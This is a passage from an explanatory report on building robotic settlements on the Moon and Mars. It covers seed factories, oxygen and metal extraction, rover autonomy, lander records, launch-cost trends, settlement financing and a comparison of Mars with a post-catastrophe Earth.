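| Freitas and Zachary, seed | 100 tonnes | 1.7 megawatts | 17 kilowatts |
| Ellery, grown module | 20 tonnes | 2 megawatts | 100 kilowatts |

The twelvefold range shows how unsettled the designs are. Metzger's refinery uses heat from focused sunlight and 10 kilowatts of electricity to make 3.15 kilograms of metal an hour, or about 3.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. That might be enough for iron, but smelters on Earth use about 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity to make a kilogram of aluminium. Metzger and colleagues plan for far more solar power than they estimate their machines need, so the scheme could still work if their estimate is too low. At Ellery's figure, 1.6 million modules would use about as much electricity as the world does now.

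Away from the poles, the lunar night lasts two weeks. Ellery would therefore build nuclear reactors from lunar material, based on Britain's old Magnox design, which runs on natural uranium and uses graphite to slow the neutrons. Such reactors have to be large. The first one to use natural uranium and graphite, built in Chicago in 1942, contained about 350 tonnes of graphite. Carbon makes up only about 100 parts per million of lunar material, so producing that much graphite would mean processing at least 3.5 million tonnes of material, unless the carbon came from asteroids. One reactor could serve many modules, but a 20-tonne seed would have to start with solar cells or a reactor from Earth.

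### What AI can take over

Freitas and Zachary's central computer had to schedule production, inspect parts, direct repairs and respond to emergencies. Their design let people on Earth do some of this by remote control. Remote control becomes impractical as the machines multiply, and impossible if nobody is left on Earth. AI could plan the work, trace a run of bad castings to a worn mould, and redesign a part when a metal runs short. Before launch, it could also search for designs that use fewer materials and fewer kinds of parts.

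Metzger and colleagues relied on a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to reach the level of a lizard by 2020, a mouse by 2030, a monkey by 2040 and a human by 2050. He expected abstract reasoning to come last, but software could write programs and prove theorems before robots could reliably handle unfamiliar objects. Automated planning and design are therefore likely to be ready before robots that can carry them out.

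Better software can't remove the physical limits. A furnace still needs time to melt rock, bearings wear, and a printer that deposits 0.1 kilograms an hour takes 1,500 hours to make a 150-kilogram robot. AI also requires processors, which Metzger's factory would have to import until it could make good enough chips itself.

### A factory that only keeps up

A refuge doesn't need to grow forever. Once it has enough equipment, its factory only has to replace what wears out, so it matters much less if the factory can't make every part itself.

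A settlement of 1,000 people with 10,000 tonnes of equipment that lasts 20 years on average would have to replace 500 tonnes a year, or 25,000 tonnes over fifty years. A factory at 96% closure could make all but 1,000 tonnes of that, which the settlement would have to store in advance. At 99% closure, it would need to store only 250 tonnes. A seed factory could therefore give a refuge decades of independence well before it could make a complete copy of itself, as long as the stored parts stayed usable and included every kind the factory couldn't make.

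## What can robots extract and build on the Moon and Mars today?

A settlement's factory can replace worn-out machines only if robots keep bringing it metal, gases and water. Making air, water, fuel, metal and building material from what is found at the site is called in-situ resource utilization (ISRU). So far, ISRU has produced only 122 grams of oxygen off Earth, all of it made by a rover on Mars. Nobody has extracted metal or usable amounts of water on the Moon or Mars, and no robot has built a structure on either from local material. Most of the processes work on Earth, but usually for hours or days at a time and with engineers nearby.

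### Oxygen from Martian air

The air on Mars is thin and about 95% carbon dioxide. MOXIE, a device the size of a microwave oven on NASA's Perseverance rover, compressed this air, heated it to about 800°C and used electricity to split it:

2CO₂ → 2CO + O₂

MOXIE, an experimental device on Mars, made oxygen 16 times between 2021 and 2023, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Oxygen-Generating Experiment MOXIE Completes Mars Mission* (2023). Its ceramic layer let oxygen through and held back carbon monoxide. At its best, it made 12 grams of oxygen an hour, twice NASA's goal, at a purity of 98% or better. It also worked at night and in the season when the air is thinnest.

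MOXIE's results are strong evidence that the chemistry works on Mars, but they show little about how long the equipment would last. Even at half its best rate, MOXIE would have made all 122 grams in about 20 hours, whereas a plant that refuelled a ship would have to run for about two years.

The ship would also need far more oxygen. SpaceX's Starship burns about 3.6 kilograms of oxygen for each kilogram of methane, so a version that holds 1,200 tonnes of propellant needs about 940 tonnes of oxygen to fill up for the trip home. Earth and Mars line up for such trips every 26 months, or about 18,700 hours. To fill the tanks in that time, a plant would have to make

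940,000 kg ÷ 18,700 h ≈ 50 kg per hour,

or about 4,200 times MOXIE's best rate. MOXIE itself would take about 8,900 years. Versions of Starship with larger tanks would need even more.

MOXIE drew about 300 watts, so a plant of that size with the same efficiency would need 1.25 megawatts. It would also have to liquefy the oxygen and keep it cold, which MOXIE did not do. NASA JPL says the next step is a full-scale system that does all this.

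### Methane from air and ice

Starship's methane could come from the Sabatier reaction, which combines carbon dioxide with hydrogen over a hot metal catalyst:

CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O

Electricity then splits the water into oxygen and hydrogen, and the hydrogen goes back into the reactor. This supplies only half the hydrogen the reaction needs. If robots can mine ice for the rest, the whole process becomes

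CO₂ + 2H₂O → CH₄ + 2O₂.

Making methane from water and carbon dioxide yields 4 kilograms of oxygen per kilogram of methane, slightly more than Starship burns, so a site with plenty of ice would not need a scaled-up MOXIE. Filling Starship's tanks would take about 590 tonnes of water. Splitting water takes about 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen, so filling the tanks over 26 months would require a constant supply of about 350 kilowatts. Melting the ice and liquefying the gases would take more power.

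The reactor is easier than the mining, which is much less advanced. A reactor of this type ran on the International Space Station for several years from 2010, recovering water from the carbon dioxide the crew breathed out. In 2008, NASA's Phoenix lander scraped up ice near the Martian north pole and heated a small sample to confirm that it was water, but a refuelling plant would need about 750 kilograms of water a day.

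Nobody yet knows how much ice a robot could reach on the Moon. The best places to look are craters near the poles that never get sunlight. China's Chang'e-7 mission has a hopping probe that should enter one of these craters and measure the water, according to Space Daily's *China built Chang’e‑7 to place a rover and hopping probe* (2026). But China has postponed the launch until 2027 after a storm made the mission miss its launch window (RexMolón's *China aplaza la misión lunar Chang’e-7 y la búsqueda de agua*).

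Ordinary lunar soil also contains a little water. In July 2025, researchers reported using concentrated light to release water from soil that Chang'e-5 had brought back, and feeding that water directly into further reactions (Space Daily's *Researchers extracted water directly from lunar soil in July 2025* (2026)). The mission returned only 1.7 kilograms of soil.

### Oxygen and metal from melted rock

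Even without ice, the Moon has plenty of oxygen. Oxygen makes up about 40% of the regolith by weight, but it is tightly bound to silicon, iron, aluminium and other elements. One way to free it is to heat an iron-titanium mineral with hydrogen, but hydrogen is scarce on the Moon and some would leak away. Another method, molten regolith electrolysis, needs only soil and a lot of electricity. A current through the melted soil draws oxygen to one electrode, where it bubbles off, while metal collects at the bottom.

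*Zapping Moon Dirt With Electricity Could Keep Future Astronauts Breathing* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes a test of this method by NASA and the Houston company Lunar Resources. The team put 25 kilograms of artificial regolith in a near-vacuum chamber and heated it to about 1,400°C over two days. They then applied 210 amps at 45 volts, which raised the temperature above 1,700°C. In nine hours the reactor made 575 grams of oxygen, just under 6% of the oxygen in the regolith.

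At that current and voltage, the reactor would use about 148 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of oxygen, not counting the two days of heating. A person breathes about 0.84 kilograms of oxygen a day, so making oxygen for each resident would take about 5 kilowatts of continuous power. A larger reactor should use less energy per kilogram because it loses less of its heat through the walls. Recycling the air would also reduce how much new oxygen people need.

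Blue Origin, the space company founded by Jeff Bezos, also wants to extract the metals. Its Blue Alchemist process separates iron, then silicon, then aluminium from molten regolith. In 2023 the company said it had made working solar cells from artificial regolith, and NASA awarded it about $35 million to develop the process. In September 2025 Blue Origin announced that the design had passed a critical review. All this work has taken place on Earth, and the company scheduled an automated test in simulated lunar conditions for 2026.

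Durability is the main open question for both reactors. Melted rock corrodes containers and electrodes, and a settlement would need its reactor to last for years. If the electrodes have to come from Earth, a refuge on the Moon would need a stock of them to keep making its own air.

### Bricks, pads and walls

The simplest way to build on the Moon is to bring a habitat from Earth and pile soil on top to block radiation. Covering a 200-square-metre habitat with three metres of soil would take about 900 tonnes. NASA designed its prototype digging robot, IPEx, to move 10 tonnes in one lunar day, the roughly two weeks of sunlight between nights. One robot would need more than seven years to cover the habitat, and ten would need about nine months if none broke down.

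Bricks and printed walls can't easily replace a habitat's pressurised shell. Air at normal pressure pushes outwards on each square metre with a force equal to the weight of about 10 tonnes on Earth. Bricks withstand squeezing much better than pulling, and holding down a roof by weight alone would take nearly 40 metres of lunar soil. So the first uses for local material are likely to be landing pads, roads and shields, with a metal or inflatable shell to hold the air.

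The Texas company ICON has come closest to printing a whole building for space. It printed a mock Mars habitat of about 160 square metres at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Four volunteers lived in it for 378 days, until July 2024. But the printer used a concrete-like mix and worked with a human crew. For the Moon, ICON is developing a system that melts regolith with lasers, under a $57 million NASA contract that runs until 2028. In February 2025, it used a suborbital flight to test how artificial regolith flows during a few minutes of lunar gravity.

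In November 2024 a Chinese cargo ship took small bricks made from artificial lunar soil to China's space station. Astronauts placed them outside, and the first batch came back a year later. The bricks were made in ordinary laboratories, so the experiment tests only how well they withstand radiation and extreme temperatures. Another Chinese team has built a machine that focuses sunlight through optical fibres to melt artificial soil into bricks.

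A habitat also needs insulation. Researchers have made aerogels, which are very light insulating materials, from regolith and recycled paper (Dossett, 2026, *How moon dust and recycled cardboard could help NASA*). A lunar base could make them using packaging saved from its supply ships, but a refuge cut off from Earth would eventually run out of cardboard.

### What robots can do without a driver

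A radio signal reaches the Moon in about 1.3 seconds, so an operator on Earth can send a command and see the result within about three seconds. Soviet teams drove two lunar rovers this way in the 1970s. For Mars, the round trip takes between 6 and 44 minutes. If a repair had 1,000 steps and a person had to check each one before the next, the delays would add up to about 43 minutes on the Moon, but between four days and a month on Mars. An operator on Earth also can't react in time to catch a robot that is slipping. About every 26 months, the Sun blocks commands to Mars for about two weeks.

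Mars rovers therefore have to do more for themselves. Perseverance has driven about 90% of its route using its own software to spot and avoid obstacles. NASA JPL has also reported a system that lets the rover pinpoint its own location, and the rover's first AI-planned drives, in December 2025. For those drives, AI models on Earth did part of a planner's job by choosing the route from images. People still approved the plan, and engineers tested the commands on a virtual rover before sending them.

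Driving is also much easier than building. A rover can stop when its route is uncertain, and it is designed to avoid disturbing its surroundings. A construction robot has to change the ground it stands on, handle heavy loads and detect when a joint has not set properly. NASA says the Moon rovers it wants next will have only "basic autonomy" plus remote control. They must last at least a year, and uncrewed ones must be able to cover 800 kilometres.

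Robots also have to land in one piece, and the recent record is poor:

| Lander | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peregrine (Astrobotic, US) | January 2024 | Leaked fuel and never reached the Moon |
| SLIM (Japan) | January 2024 | Landed close to its target but on its nose |
| Odysseus (Intuitive Machines, US) | February 2024 | Landed and tipped over |
| Chang'e-6 (China) | June 2024 | Landed on the far side and sent back 1.9 kilograms of soil |
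| Blue Ghost (Firefly, US) | March 2025 | Landed upright and completed its mission |
| Athena (Intuitive Machines, US) | March 2025 | Landed and tipped over |
| Resilience (ispace, Japan) | June 2025 | Crashed |

Only one of the five commercial missions fully succeeded. It was the first completely successful commercial Moon landing (Dinner, 2026, *Private Blue Ghost moon lander passes critical review ahead of 2029 launch*). Odysseus, Athena and Resilience all had trouble measuring their height above the ground. Better sensors could fix that specific fault, so the record reflects how new these companies are more than any basic limit.

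NASA also lost its best test of a drill for finding ice when Athena ended up on its side. The drill was meant to bring up soil from as deep as a metre near the south pole, but operators could only move it through its range of motion before the lander's batteries ran out. Another drill, on Blue Ghost, used jets of gas to dig about a metre down, although its designers had hoped for two to three. Chang'e-6 collected its samples with a drill and a scoop. Robots can therefore take samples from the Moon, but mining would mean digging tonnes of soil for months.

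### Power through the lunar night

Every process described here needs steady power. During the two-week lunar night, temperatures fall below −130°C. Supplying 10 kilowatts throughout the night would take about 3,400 kilowatt-hours of stored solar energy, which would require about 17 tonnes of good batteries.

Sunlight reaches some ridges near the Moon's south pole most of the time, especially high above the ground. Blue Origin has announced a "Power Tower" for such places, a solar array 20 metres tall designed to produce more than 10 kilowatts (Dossett (2026), in *Blue Origin unveils huge 'Power Tower' to boost solar electricity*). At the efficiency of the Lunar Resources test, 10 kilowatts would make enough oxygen for two people.

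A nuclear reactor would work anywhere. In August 2025 NASA called for a 100-kilowatt lunar reactor weighing at most 15 tonnes and ready to launch by 2030. It would weigh less than the batteries in the example above but supply ten times as much power, day and night. China and Russia also plan a lunar reactor for the mid-2030s. No country has yet operated a reactor on the Moon or Mars. In the most relevant American test, a small reactor ran at full power for 28 hours in Nevada in 2018. NASA designed it as a step towards systems producing 1 to 10 kilowatts of electricity.

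Small nuclear devices have a much longer record. Heat from decaying plutonium has helped China's Chang'e-4 lander survive many lunar nights since 2019, though the lander is dormant while it is dark. Similar devices supply the Perseverance and Curiosity rovers with about 110 watts of electricity each, which is enough for a rover that uses power sparingly but not for a furnace.

Batteries are more practical on Mars than on the Moon because Martian nights are about as long as Earth's. But sunlight is less than half as strong as at Earth, and a dust storm can block most of it for weeks. A storm in 2018 ended the solar-powered Opportunity rover's mission. Four reactors of the kind NASA wants could supply enough power to split the water for one Starship's fuel, but little else.

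### Which plans have money behind them?

| Plan | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Griffin-1 lander with the FLIP rover | January 2027 | Funded; final preparations for launch |
| Chang'e-7 search for ice | 2027 | At the launch site; postponed |
| Two NASA rovers for the lunar south pole | 2028 | Rovers funded; delivery partly funded |
| Four more landers with NASA experiments | Late 2028 | Contracts worth about $600 million |
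| Chang'e-8 test of using lunar soil | About 2029 | In development |
| NASA's 100-kilowatt reactor | 2030 | Government target |
| NASA's permanently crewed base | 2032 | Early missions funded |
| Basic Chinese-Russian research station | 2035 | Announced |
| Tesla's Optimus robots on Mars | No firm date | Announced |

Griffin-1, the first mission on the list, will test whether a rover can survive the cold. Its half-tonne rover, FLIP, carries an unusually large battery, mainly to last through the lunar night, according to *美民間登月任務Griffin-1將啟動 載運數十年來首台美國月球車* (方, 2026). In October NASA still expected the mission to fly by the end of 2026.

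NASA has awarded $219 million to Astrolab and $220 million to Lunar Outpost for the two larger rovers, according to isstracker.pl's *NASA selects four companies for initial moon base awards*. Blue Origin will receive $188 million to prepare the deliveries, but the landing missions are options worth another $280.4 million. The rovers are supposed to carry astronauts and help prepare terrain for the base (GovConWire). Preparing terrain is the closest the funded plans come to robotic construction.

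NASA administrator Jared Isaacman wants ten robotic landings a year for three years, starting in 2027 (*NASA Awards Initial Moon Base Rover and Lander Contracts*). Even if only one in five fully succeeded, as in 2024 and 2025, that would be six successful missions. In November NASA announced up to $10 billion in contracts for launching and delivering cargo (Dinner 2026, *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts*). It also approved PROMISE, a plutonium-powered rover that could work through the night and enter shadowed craters.

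NASA still plans the programme's first crewed landing for 2028 (ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo’s urgency to build a moon base* (2026)). NASA is asking companies how they would resupply the base and rotate its crews, so it is planning a base rather than a settlement. None of the funded missions in the table includes a plant that could keep a crew supplied with air, water or metal.

Chang'e-8 may be the first mission to make building material on the Moon. China plans to use it to test ways of turning lunar soil into bricks or other parts, ahead of its planned research station with Russia. One successful brick would be an advance, because nobody has yet tried the process with untreated soil in lunar gravity and dust.

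SpaceX's plan for Mars is the most ambitious and the least certain. In March 2025 Musk said that a Starship would leave for Mars at the end of 2026 carrying Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. In February 2026 he said that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon and would begin building one on Mars in about five to seven years.

Sending robots first makes sense, because they could find ice and set up power before anyone's life depended on it. A humanoid could also use tools made for people. But Tesla's Optimus was designed for Earth, and on Mars it would need joints that keep out dust and batteries that survive nights of about −80°C. NASA's humanoid, Robonaut 2, reached the space station in 2011 and developed an electrical fault after astronauts fitted its legs. The station's crew could try to repair it, and NASA brought it back to Earth in 2018, but the first robots on Mars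 would have only other robots to repair them.

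## What would it cost to build a settlement on Mars?

Putting a million tonnes of cargo on Mars, Musk's rough figure for a self-sustaining city, would take about $23 trillion in launches at the average cost in 2025, or about $1.6 trillion at the cost one study projects for 2040. The other costs, including habitats, machines, development and decades of resupply, are harder to estimate and could total more than the launches. A refuge for 1,000 people might need only a hundredth as much cargo.

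### How fast is launch getting cheaper?

*From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) compiles cost data on 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025. In 2024 dollars, the average cost of putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit fell from $87,023 to $3,868. The race to the Moon brought it down to about $20,000 by the early 1970s, and then it hardly changed until the early 1990s.

Costs have roughly followed Wright's law, which links the cost of a product to how much of it people have made so far. If M is all the payload launched to date and c is the cost per kilogram, then

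c = c₀ × (M / M₀)^(−0.34),

where c₀ and M₀ are the values at the starting date. Each doubling of M multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.34), or about 0.79. The learning rate, which is the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, is therefore about 21%. Terzi and Nicoli's more exact figure is 21.2%.

The University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040* gives a projected launch cost of $1,569 per kilogram by 2030 and $273 by 2040. A 21.2% fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative payload would not be enough to meet that projection, because going from $3,868 to $273 would take 11 doublings, or more than 2,000 times as much cumulative payload. The projection instead uses the faster rate of decline seen since 2010, the year SpaceX's Falcon 9 first flew. It also assumes that the payload launched each year keeps growing by 13.3%, from about 4,900 tonnes in 2025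 to 9,100 in 2030 and perhaps 32,000 in 2040. With the most cautious forecast of payload growth, the cost in 2040 would be about $970 per kilogram.

Terzi and Nicoli think they are more likely to have underestimated than overestimated the fall in launch costs, because payload has grown by 31% a year since 2020. But practice with the same family of rockets has cut costs by only about 6% per doubling, and most of the fall over the past three decades has come from moving cargo to cheaper rockets. The projection therefore relies on new rockets, above all SpaceX's Starship, being much cheaper than the old ones. Terzi told Space.com that forecasting is very hard when trends are changing this quickly (Choi (2026), in *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960*). Space debris, a monopoly or governments' preference for their own rockets could slow the fall.

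### Why customers haven't seen the savings

These figures are estimates of the cost of building rockets and preparing them for flight. They exclude development costs, and they are not the prices customers pay. Rao (2026), in *Prices and Competition in Vertically Integrated Launch Markets*, estimates that experience should have cut the real cost of a Falcon 9 launch by about 70% between 2012 and 2026. Over the same period, SpaceX's advertised price fell by less than 6% after inflation, from $54 million to about $51 million in 2012 dollars. If SpaceX had passed on the whole estimated saving, the price would now be about $16 million in 2012 dollars.

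The 70% comes from a standard learning curve rather than SpaceX's accounts, so the true saving could be smaller. Rao attributes the gap to SpaceX being its own biggest customer. About three-fifths of Falcon 9 flights carry satellites for Starlink, its internet service. If using a flight for Starlink would bring in $50 million after paying for the satellites, SpaceX has no reason to sell that flight for less, whether the launch costs it $30 million or $15 million. This holds only while SpaceX could profitably use more launches than it has, so a large surplus of Starships might bring prices down.

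In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) found that SpaceX's launch price per kilogram fell by about 20% for each doubling of the mass launched, from its first small rocket to Falcon Heavy. The largest drops came when SpaceX introduced Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy. The researchers project a price below $200 per kilogram by about 2035 if Starship flies around 180 times a year.

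### What Starship has done so far

Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its fourteenth flight. One of the upper stage's six engines shut down early, and SpaceX announced that it would not attempt orbit, but controllers then decided to continue. The upper stage released 26 Starlink satellites before splashing down early in the Pacific (Foust (2026), in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*).

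The next flight went better. On 14 November, after 22.5 hours in space, the upper stage returned to Texas, where the launch tower caught it with two mechanical arms (Boyle (2026), in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*). The booster, or lower stage, came down at sea because of a fuel-system alarm. SpaceX had caught boosters three times before and flown two of them again in 2025, but it has never reused an upper stage. Both stages for the sixteenth flight are new (Lausson (2026), in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant*), and SpaceX plans to launch them no earlier than 16 December.

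A Starship bound for Mars also has to refuel in orbit, because it uses most of its propellant reaching orbit. Spacecraft have transferred ordinary propellants in orbit since 1978, but nobody has moved hundreds of tonnes of very cold methane and oxygen from one ship to another. By August, SpaceX had only moved several tonnes of oxygen between tanks on the same ship (Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026)), and by early November it had still not refuelled one Starship from another. It is also unclear how many refuelling flights a Moon landing would need. *SpaceX Starship Will Need To Re-Fuel 22 Times In Space* (Werner, 2026) gives 22, while *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (Dinner, 2026) describes the number as unknown.

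Musk's forecasts for the next test flight have usually been wrong by weeks or months, and his forecasts for Mars by many years:

| Date of forecast | What Musk expected | What happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Two cargo ships land on Mars in 2022 | None has left Earth orbit |
| 2017 | People fly to Mars in 2024 | Nobody has flown on a Starship |
| March 2025 | A Starship leaves for Mars at the end of 2026 | SpaceX is preparing another test flight instead |
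| August 2026 | The tower tries to catch the ship on Flight 14, at the end of August | Flight 14 flew a month late and ended at sea; the catch came on Flight 15 |
| September 2026 | Both stages fly again at the end of 2026 or, more likely, early in 2027 | Not yet |

When Musk put the Moon ahead of Mars in February 2026, he thought a city on the Moon might take less than ten years, compared with more than twenty for one on Mars. He now expects Starship to land on the Moon at the end of 2028 and on Mars, without a crew, in five to six years (Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026)). The expected wait for a first Mars landing is therefore at least as long as it was in 2017, when the landing was expected in five years.

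SpaceX has made real progress in that time, and a rocket that can put satellites into orbit and return is much better evidence than a slide presentation. But the record is a good reason to doubt any date for a Mars city. Musk forecast that up to tens of thousands of people would go to a Moon base within ten years, and he himself called this rather outrageous, since only about a dozen people have ever been to the Moon (Folk (2026), in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*).

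### The launch bill for a million tonnes

Most of what a Mars mission puts into orbit is propellant for the rest of the trip. Suppose an empty Starship weighs 120 tonnes and carries 100 tonnes of cargo. Leaving Earth orbit and landing on Mars takes a total change in speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, with the Martian air doing most of the braking. The engines' exhaust leaves at about 3.7 kilometres per second, so the rocket equation gives

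propellant = 220 × (e^(4.5/3.7) − 1) ≈ 520 tonnes.

Landing 100 tonnes of cargo on Mars takes 620 tonnes in orbit, including the cargo, so landing a million tonnes would take about 6 million. A Moon lander needs more refuelling than a Mars lander because the Moon has no air to slow it down and the lander has to carry its crew back up.

| Cost per kilogram to orbit | Where the figure comes from | Launch bill |
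|---|---|---|
| $3,868 | Average in 2025 | $23.2 trillion |
| $967 | Terzi and Nicoli's most cautious forecast for 2040 | $5.8 trillion |
| $273 | Their central forecast for 2040 | $1.6 trillion |
| $60 | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, if SpaceX uses Starship's parts ten times | $360 billion |

If each ship departed with 1,200 tonnes of propellant to make the trip faster, the ratio would be 13 to one and every bill would more than double. But launching so much cargo would give SpaceX a lot of practice, which might push costs well below $273.

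The number of flights may be a bigger obstacle than the price. Launching 6 million tonnes would take 60,000 flights carrying 100 tonnes each. To finish in twenty years, SpaceX would need to launch about eight a day. In 2025 it launched a Falcon 9 about once every two days. If the world launched 32,000 tonnes a year, as Terzi expects for 2040, and all of it went towards Mars, launching the 6 million tonnes would take nearly 190 years.

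The estimate also excludes the cost of the 10,000 ships that land on Mars. If each ship cost $50 million and stayed there as housing or scrap, the ships would add $500 billion. To return, they would need large propellant plants, which nobody has yet built on Mars.

### What launch leaves out

The cargo could cost more than sending it. A family car costs roughly $20 a kilogram and an airliner roughly $1,000, so a million tonnes of equipment would cost $20 billion at car prices and $1 trillion at airliner prices. NASA's Curiosity rover cost more than $2 million a kilogram, because engineers had to design and test a single machine that nobody could repair. A settlement could not afford much equipment at that price, so it would mostly need mass-produced machines, which somebody would first have to pay to develop.

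Donofrio and Kirk (2021) give one of the few estimates of the total cost in *Plan for Building a 1000 Person Martian Colony*. They expect a colony that starts with 1,000 people to cost $500 billion to $1 trillion before it becomes self-sufficient, or $500 million to $1 billion per original settler. They expect a safer approach to cost tens of trillions. They think full self-sufficiency would take at least 25 to 50 years and a population in the hundreds of thousands.

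Transport might be only a small part of the total cost. Their first shipments would consist of 800 tonnes of food and water for the eight-month flight, 250 tonnes of food for the first months, 445 tonnes of shelters, and about 100 tonnes of robots and generators. At the $500 per kilogram they assume for cargo to Mars, sending all this would cost about $800 million, or less than 0.2% of even the lowest total. That rate is optimistic, because with six tonnes in orbit per tonne landed, it would require launches at about $83 per kilogram. But even at the 2025 average launch price, the shipments would cost about $37 billion.

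Resupply costs are harder to avoid. A settlement of 1,000 people might need 500 tonnes of replacement equipment a year. If it all came from Earth, transport alone would cost about $820 million a year at the price projected for 2040, or $11.6 billion at the average 2025 price. For comparison, Turchin and Green's purpose-built submarine refuge would cost $2 billion in total, though it would not last nearly as long without outside help.

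### Who would pay?

Borrowing $1.6 trillion at 5% interest would cost about $80 billion a year, before the settlement bought any equipment. Exports could hardly cover that. Goods from Mars would have to sell for more than the cost of shipping them, and Earth already has its own iron, water and sand. Robert Zubrin has suggested selling deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that is about five times as common in Martian water as in Earth's, and licensing inventions that settlers make to cope with a shortage of labour. If deuterium earned a profit of $10,000 a kilogram, the settlement would have to sell 8,000 tonnes a year to pay the interest. Inventions cost almost nothing to transmit, but the settlers would be competing with AI systems and laboratories on Earth.

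Tourism has at least one interested customer, the cryptocurrency investor Chun Wang, who plans to fly around Mars on a Starship. Donofrio and Kirk count tourism as a reason to settle near Valles Marineris, a canyon about 4,000 kilometres long. But an ordinary round trip takes more than two years, which few people could spare even if they had the money. Cheap transport doesn't guarantee customers. In the investor's essay *Starship’s real test may begin after launch*, Galinger (2026) warns that Starship could make some space businesses physically possible without making them profitable.

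Governments would have to agree on a way to recognise land titles before anyone could sell land on Mars to fund a settlement. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory on other worlds, and American law gives companies rights to the resources they extract but not to the ground. Mars has about 145 million square kilometres of surface, so selling all of it at $11,000 per square kilometre, or about $110 a hectare, would raise $1.6 trillion, but buyers would have to want land that they might never be able to reach.

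Governments have the best reason to pay for insurance against extinction, because it would benefit everyone, including people not yet born, and no company can charge the people who benefit. But $1.6 trillion is more than 60 years of NASA's budget. Governments that feared depending on SpaceX might also insist on their own, more expensive rockets.

The remaining potential funders are founders such as Musk, whose share award gives him a reason to keep pursuing a settlement. SpaceX's share sale raised about $75 billion, which would cover less than 5% of the launches at $273 a kilogram. Even if SpaceX charged the settlement nothing, it would give up the money that each launch could have earned from Starlink. Investors may tolerate that for a while, but a settlement would need their support for decades. SpaceX's shift in focus from Mars to the Moon in February shows how quickly a founder's priorities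 can change. If the settlement still needed spare parts from Earth, losing its sponsor could endanger it as much as a catastrophe on Earth would.

### Do robots make it cheaper?

Robots would probably be much cheaper workers than people. Suppose a 100-kilogram robot costs $100,000 to make and lasts ten years. Landing it on Mars at the price projected for 2040 would cost about $164,000, so the robot would cost about $26,000 a year before power and repairs. Handmer estimated that keeping a worker on Mars would initially cost $10 million a year. A robot that did only 1% of a person's work could therefore still cost less for the same amount of work, if people didn't have to spend much time fixing it.

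Donofrio and Kirk would send robots and nuclear generators ahead of the settlers, which would save the cost of feeding a construction crew. Robots would save less after the settlers arrive, because a refuge needs residents even if there is no work for them, and those residents need food and air.

Robots that make things on Mars would save the most money. If they could produce 96% of the million tonnes from local material, Earth would have to send only 40,000 tonnes. The launch bill would drop from $1.6 trillion to about $66 billion at the 2040 projection, or from $23 trillion to about $930 billion at the 2025 average. But the remaining 4% would include the chips, bearings and precision instruments, which cost the most per kilogram. At $10,000 a kilogram, the 40,000 tonnes would cost $400 billion to buy, about six times as much as launching them at the 2040 projection.

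Robots could therefore greatly reduce the total cost, and most of what remained would go to equipment and development. The most expensive step might be developing a factory that can make 96% of its own mass, because nobody has come close to doing it. The settlement might not have to pay for all of that development, because mining companies and manufacturers on Earth also want robots that can dig, repair machines and work without supervision. They can start earning money from these robots long before anyone lands on Mars.

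## Would Mars be safer than Earth after a catastrophe?

Earth would be safer than Mars after almost every catastrophe that people have proposed. Even after an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, Earth would still have breathable air, oceans and the gravity that human bodies evolved in, none of which Mars has. Mars could still be safer from a few threats that spread with people or hunt them down, because its distance from Earth could stop some of them.

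### The case for Earth

The biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith spent four years researching their book *A City on Mars* (2023) and grew more pessimistic as they went. In Atmos' *Sorry, Billionaires. Space Won’t Be Our Climate Haven*, an essay based partly on the book, they write that an Earth with climate change, nuclear war, zombies and werewolves would still be "a way better place than Mars". The argument behind the joke has three steps:

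1. People need air, pressure, water, warmth, soil and shielding from radiation.
2. After almost any catastrophe, Earth would keep more of these than Mars has now.
3. The same effort would therefore protect more people on Earth.

People need air pressure most urgently, and without it they pass out in about 15 seconds. Cold can kill within hours, thirst within days and hunger within weeks, while the radiation on Mars would usually take years to do serious harm. In one of Turyshev's examples, a hole in a Martian habitat lets out a fifth of the air in two to three minutes. The same hole in a bunker on Earth would usually cause only a draught.

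How habitable Earth would remain depends on the disaster. In 2017, Julia Brugger and colleagues simulated the impact that killed the dinosaurs and found that the average temperature fell by at least 26°C. The same year, Charles Bardeen and colleagues calculated that soot from fires after the impact could have made it too dark for photosynthesis for nearly two years. Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in 2007 that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia would cool the world by 7 to 8°C for several years. Extreme warming has no agreed definition, so the table below uses 10°C, about three times the warming in most forecasts for 2100 under current policies.

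The Martian temperature comes from *When Worlds Collide, or Not*, The Common Reader's review of the Weinersmiths' book. Earth's natural radiation dose comes from *Radiation on Earth or in Space*. Doses are in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that reflects how much harm the radiation is likely to do.

| | Mars now | Earth after a dinosaur-killing impact | Earth in a nuclear winter | Earth 10°C warmer | Main sources |
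|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pressure | 600 pascals, mostly carbon dioxide | 101,000 pascals, breathable but smoky | 101,000 pascals, breathable | 101,000 pascals, breathable | Turyshev for Mars |
| Average temperature | −60°C | −11°C or lower | 7–8°C | 25°C | The Common Reader; Brugger; Robock |
| Radiation per year | 232 mSv | 2.4 mSv | 2.4 mSv plus fallout, deadly in places at first | 2.4 mSv | Turyshev; *Radiation on Earth or in Space* |
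| Water | Ice and water bound in minerals | Oceans, partly frozen | Oceans and rivers, some frozen | Oceans and rivers, with worse droughts | Turyshev for Mars |
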